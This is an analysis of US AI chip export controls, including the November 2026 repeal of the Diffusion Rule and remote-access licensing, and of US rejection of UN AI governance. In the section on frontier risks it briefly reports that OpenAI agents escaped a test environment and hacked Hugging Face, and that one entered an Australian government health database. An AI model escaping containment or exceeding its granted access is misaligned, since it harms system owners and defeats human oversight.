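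The promised replacement for the Diffusion Rule seemed close on February 26, 2026, when the White House's regulatory office received a final rule titled "AI Action Plan Implementation". Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends AI Action Plan Final Rule to OMB* (2026) quotes the government's regulatory agenda, in which BIS planned to rescind "portions" of the Diffusion Rule and write a "more streamlined framework". Press accounts in early March described a more ambitious draft that would have required permits worldwide, with stricter conditions for larger orders. Small installations would have received a simplified review, while the largest, of around 200,000 chips, would have needed commitments from the buyer's government, possibly including investment in American AI. BIS withdrew the rule on March 13 without explaining why. The Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations, as Miller & Chevalier's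 *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) noted that summer.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS repealed the AI Diffusion Rule in an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50) that took effect on November 19, 2026. Gayed (2026) gives its Federal Register citation as 91 FR 74970 in *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) "formally rescinds the regulations implementing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule" and adds that BIS never enforced them. Morrison Foerster found that two provisions survived: an exception for shipments to manufacturers and warehouses, and the worldwide claim over foreign-made chips.

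Unusually, BIS said in its press release that the new rule was written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had by then left as Nvidia's chief executive.

**Remote access.** BIS had held since 2009 that renting out computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The new control therefore regulates the chips instead of the rental. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips needs a license if they know that a data center will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or the arms-embargoed countries. If a data center takes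 on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a license too. Centers that already had such customers when the rule came out have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to comply. Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees next, are exempt.

This threshold is low, equal to about 760 H100s, which would take more than ten years to perform 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision and 40% of peak speed. It applies to each data center, or to a group of centers linked closely enough to work as one, so a Chinese company could try to rent smaller amounts from many unconnected providers. That would be a poor way to train a large model, because the chips need to exchange data constantly, but it might work well enough for answering users' queries.

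BIS restored the older license requirements, which cover China, the Gulf states and a few dozen other countries. It also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk that buyers there would divert chips. BIS threatened import restrictions or a lower export control status for countries that tolerate evasion.

Exporters can ship chips to US-headquartered companies in the five added countries without a license, as long as they report the shipments. A US cloud provider can therefore expand in Malaysia without the 7% limit it would have faced under Biden's rule, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to apply for a license.

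The remote-access control was popular with China hawks in Congress. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, praised it in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Data center operators have more reason to worry, and Morrison Foerster considers some of BIS's assertions about the legality of their past deals with Chinese customers "contestable".

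### How much of Biden's design returned

| Element | AI Diffusion Rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a license | Everywhere, with exceptions | The countries covered before 2025, plus five |
| National quotas | 790 million TPP, up to double with assurances | None |
| US companies abroad | At most 7% of their computing power in any one middle-group country | No license in the five added countries if the exporter reports |
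| Remote use by Chinese companies | Limits on training the most advanced closed models | License above 12 million TPP, for training or inference |
| Weights of closed models | License above 10^26 operations | No control |
| Regular reports on clusters | From approved operators, twice a year | None comparable |

Most of the rule's design did not come back. Most countries in the middle group, including Poland and Switzerland, can again buy as many chips as they can pay for, unless they serve Chinese customers. The most regrettable loss is the security standards for data centers. They would have protected chips and model weights from theft, which a license requirement does not do, and approved operators could have followed them without national quotas.

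The idea that a buyer's headquarters matters as much as its location has returned, along with licensing for part of the middle group and privileges for American companies. The Trump administration has restricted remote access by Chinese companies more than Biden's did, since the Diffusion Rule expressly allowed approved operators to rent out chips for inference. The geographic reach could also grow again, because the Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

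## The AI Action Plan and the rejection of UN governance of AI

At the UN, the United States went from sponsoring resolutions on AI under Biden to voting against them under Trump. Its position on compute changed much less, because neither administration supported declaring American clusters to an international body.

### What the Biden administration signed

US support for international AI principles goes back to Trump's first term. The United States endorsed the OECD's AI Principles in 2019 and helped found the Global Partnership on AI in 2020, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Biden administration then made five main commitments.

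| Commitment | What the United States agreed to | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Identify the risks of frontier AI together with other countries, and support shared safety research | Political statement |
| UN General Assembly resolution, March 2024 | Promote "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI for development | Recommendation |
| Council of Europe convention on AI, September 2024 | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when using AI | Treaty, but binding only on states that ratify it; the Biden administration signed and did not ratify |
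| Global Digital Compact, September 2024 | Set up a UN scientific panel and a regular dialogue on AI | Political commitment |
| International network of AI safety institutes, November 2024 | Share research and test models jointly | Voluntary |

The United States initiated the General Assembly resolution, more than 120 countries co-sponsored it, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote. Global Issues' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024) reports that the Assembly called on states to stop using AI systems that cannot comply with human rights law. However, the resolution left each government to judge its own systems.

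None of the five involved declaring clusters, so an international register of them was well outside Biden's foreign policy too. The safety institutes did the most technical work, but testing a model reveals little about where its developer keeps the chips. In September 2024, a UN advisory body discussed a stronger institution that could monitor and verify what states were doing, and concluded that it might become necessary if the risks grew. For the time being, it recommended only the panel and the dialogue, which governments wrote into the Global Digital Compact the same month.

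### The AI Action Plan

The Trump administration published its AI Action Plan in July 2025. The plan has three pillars: faster innovation, more infrastructure such as data centers and power plants, and American leadership in AI diplomacy and security. Most of the material relevant to international oversight is in the third pillar.

**Evaluating models.** The administration wanted to work with developers to test frontier models for national security risks, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It put the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, in charge. CAISI was also to study foreign models for security flaws and hostile influence. By May 2026, it had testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, as well as older ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer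 of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

The AI Action Plan called for the Commerce Department and the White House to explore with industry whether advanced chips could confirm their own location, so that the government would know if they had reached a country of concern. An international register of chips would need the same technology, but under the plan the US would use the information to enforce its own export controls, and other governments would have no right to it.

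The plan called for selling complete packages of American AI to any country willing to join an American-led AI alliance. This proposal became the American AI Exports Program. Allies would also have to match US export controls. If they sold rivals goods that American companies were barred from selling, the plan recommended that the United States consider imposing tariffs and applying its export controls to foreign-made goods.

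**Countering China in international bodies.** The administration complained that many international efforts promoted "burdensome regulations" and "cultural agendas that do not align with American values", and that China had too much influence over them. It wanted US diplomats to use their position in these bodies to argue for looser rules. This stopped short of rejecting the bodies altogether, and CSIS noted the difference when US officials took a harder line at the UN two months later.

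### August and September 2025

On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual meeting open to all member states. No country requested a vote on the resolution. The United States could have done so, since at the same meeting it requested a vote on an unrelated text about the Commonwealth of Independent States and cast the only vote against it. The UN's official meeting summary, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, records no American objection to the AI resolution.

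In his September 23 address to the Assembly, Trump proposed an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance, and said he hoped the UN would play a constructive part. The convention, in force since 1975, has no inspection body, and in 2001 the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections. Trump was therefore open to international verification of a dangerous technology, but he did not propose it for AI.

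The next day Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States "totally" rejected efforts by international bodies to "assert centralized control and global governance of AI". In the automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), most of the rest of his statement describes what the United States would do instead. It would sell American AI abroad and help allies build "sovereign AI ecosystems" on secure American technology. It would hold its own national security uses of AI to the standards of US privacy and civil liberties law. Kratsios also spoke warmly of diplomacy and the "cooperation of statesmen", but he ruled out giving an institution authority over the technology.

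The UN was not creating such an institution that week. The new panel could only write reports, and the dialogue could only hold meetings. But Kratsios's objection had some basis. Earlier in the same meeting, UN Secretary-General António Guterres had called for "coherent global regulatory frameworks" and a binding treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the Council that countries that distrust each other would need technology to verify any agreement on AI, as they had for nuclear weapons. Someone who expected the forum to develop into an inspectorate would have had reason to object early.

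The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue on September 25. The United States stayed away, although Microsoft and Meta took part.

### The American case and the replies

Kratsios argued that a good future with AI depends on "the independence and sovereignty of nations". Many developing countries also care about sovereignty, but they worry more about American companies than the UN. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a global framework because a few countries and firms had so much power over everyone else. Pakistan's defense minister warned against AI becoming a tool of coercion or monopoly. The US position is awkward because a government that buys American chips to gain independence is still subject to US export controls.

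**Bureaucracy.** Kratsios argued that heavy regulation stifles innovation and concentrates power, which makes tyranny more likely. He dismissed "so-called existential risk" as an ideological fixation, alongside social equity and "climate catastrophism". Guterres pointed to nuclear arms control and aviation safety as cases where countries had agreed on rules for dangerous technologies. Aviation supports his case better, because air travel has grown enormously under common safety standards. But regulators can usually find the cause of a plane crash, whereas the science of AI safety is much less mature.

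China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, backed a central role for the UN and in the same speech condemned "artificially imposed technological barriers", which CSIS reads as a reference to US export controls. CSIS also argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees UN governance as a way to weaken American leadership. This supports the administration's suspicions, but a US absence also helps China, which CSIS expected to fill the gap. China has so far done so only in part. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish its World AI Cooperation Organization, but no Western country joined and few African ones did.

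UN procedures are slow. Governments committed to the scientific panel in September 2024 and got its first report 22 months later, in July 2026. The panel estimates that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle doubles every four to seven months, so it would have grown between 9-fold and 45-fold in that time. No yearly report seems able to keep up with that growth. National governments can also be slow. The Trump administration took 18 months to replace the AI Diffusion Rule after announcing that it would.

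Critics outside government mostly worried about what would happen in an emergency. Axios' *The world pushes ahead on AI safety* warned that the United States might not be part of any global agreement on how to respond to an AI disaster. Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*, by contrast, praised Kratsios for making clear that the UN would not dictate American policy. The two positions are compatible, since a country can refuse to take orders from the UN and still want a way to contact other governments when an AI system causes damage across a border.

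### The panel vote and the New Delhi summit

On February 12, 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting no and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The Associated Press's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes the US representative, Lauren Lovelace, calling the panel "a significant overreach of the U.N.'s mandate and competence". Lovelace also said the United States would not cede authority to bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

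The overreach argument applied equally in August 2025, when the United States did not block the panel, but the complaint about selection was new. Guterres replied that three UN bodies had reviewed more than 2,600 candidates. The panel included two Americans and two Chinese members, which does not suggest that China had taken it over. Ukraine, however, abstained because it objected to a Russian member.

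A week later in New Delhi, in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) repeated that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI, and said the UN dialogue maintained "a general atmosphere of fear". He compared AI to nuclear power, which in his view had promised abundance until fear got in the way. He argued that AI governance "must be local". He also said that Trump had repealed the Diffusion Rule, but BIS did not repeal it until nine months after the speech.

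The speech made more concrete offers than the one in New York. Several US agencies and a new World Bank fund would help developing countries pay for American AI, and a new Peace Corps initiative, the Tech Prosperity Corps, would send volunteers to help them use it. A standards initiative for AI agents would be open but led by industry. All of this would make American AI easier to buy and use, which many of the governments in the room wanted, but it would give them no say over how American companies develop the technology.

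### Pax Silica and the Geneva dialogue

The administration was more willing to work with groups it had assembled itself. In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, said the United States opposed working with international governing bodies on AI frameworks but was talking with allies about how to respond to certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

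Helberg's department runs Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths. At its summit on June 25 and 26, the United States and 34 other countries signed a joint statement favoring a pro-growth approach to AI. Ten new partners, including Germany and the EU, joined Pax Silica itself, bringing the number of signatories to its nonbinding declaration to 24.

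Pax Silica's members have more in common than the UN's do, and they cover important parts of the chip supply chain. If the administration ever wanted to share information about large clusters with other governments, the group would be a natural place to start. So far its work is about trade, and one planned project would track shipments of chips and minerals, beginning with Panama's ports. Participants in a discussion summarized by Tanner and colleagues questioned what the group could offer without a public roadmap. They also said that, after the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models.

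The first full session of the UN's Global Dialogue took place in Geneva on July 6 and 7. This time the United States attended, with a low-level delegation. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke about adoption, economic growth and liberty. The administration had evidently decided that it could take part in the discussions while rejecting UN governance of AI.

The scientific panel presented its preliminary report there. The panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. These shares match those that Epoch AI published in 2025 from a dataset of roughly 500 systems. Epoch AI had compiled the dataset largely from public information and thought it covered only 10% to 20% of the world total. The panel probably had no better data. A register of large clusters would have given it actual figures, but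 no government has agreed to supply them. The panel's co-chairs chose not to make policy recommendations because they feared politicizing the evidence.

### Frontier risks and talks with China

By September 2026, the case for some kind of international coordination had become stronger. In July, AI agents built by OpenAI had escaped from a test environment and hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face. On September 23, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database. The Security Council met the same day to discuss frontier AI, including the possible loss of human control. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes the meeting as the Council's first devoted to such risks.

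Kratsios told the Council that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This position is slightly softer than the one in 2025 because it accepts the dialogue. Trump wanted AI left "exactly where it is", and *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted his stance even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Yet six days after the Council meeting, Trump signed the voluntary accord in which six American companies promised to monitor their models' alignment. The administration was willing to treat loss of control as a domestic problem, as long as companies handled it.

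The Trump administration was willing to discuss AI risks with China directly. The Biden administration had tried this in Geneva in 2024 and achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Later in 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the Geneva channel lapsed when Trump took office, mainly because generalist diplomats ran it and neither government had put an institution with technical expertise in charge.

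Trump and Xi revived the idea at their 2026 summit, and by late September the two governments had reached what the Center on International Cooperation calls a narrow deal on AI incidents. Most American advice has been to keep such talks modest. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommended exchanging technical practices on matters like cybersecurity and keeping export controls out of the talks. The Carnegie Endowment opposed any deal that traded chips for Chinese safety commitments.

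That advice is sensible for a first round, but it leaves compute out of the talks. If the panel's figures are roughly right, the United States and China together have about 90% of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so a mutual declaration would cover most of what a global register would, without the UN. But each country would have to tell its main rival where its most valuable computers are, which is a lot to ask of governments that have only just agreed to talk about incidents.

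### The vote of November 2026

In late November 2026, the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic matters, approved a Russian draft resolution on AI governance by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions. *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), a report in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, lists Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua as co-sponsors but gives the number of abstentions as 42. The draft affirms the UN's role in bringing countries together on non-military uses of AI in development, and addresses support for the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue.

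The United States and the EU both appear to have voted against the UN committee's AI governance draft. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) describes their objections and those of the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, then says that Japan, Paraguay, Switzerland and Norway "also" voted no. With all 27 EU members, these countries account for 36 of the 57 votes against. Without the EU, they account for only nine, and it is hard to see who would have cast the other 48.

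The United States complained that the draft favored particular technologies and approaches. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that it departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital process, probably next year's review of the Global Digital Compact, before the real discussions had begun. Canada said its objections were mainly procedural. Russia denied that the draft duplicated existing work. Its deputy UN representative, Dmitry Chumakov, said the draft had won support from countries that wanted a digital future free from the dictates of certain states and corporations.

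Europe still does not share the American view. In February, European governments voted for the scientific panel that the United States opposed, and in Geneva the EU argued for a credible, independent scientific baseline. Not all of the 79 countries that voted yes were endorsing Russia's vision of AI. Mexico voted yes but insisted that the panel and the dialogue keep their existing mandates. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take part in the next dialogue.

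The full General Assembly is due to consider the draft in December. Abstentions do not count toward the majority, so the draft would pass with 58% if countries voted the same way again. It would not bind the United States even if it passed.
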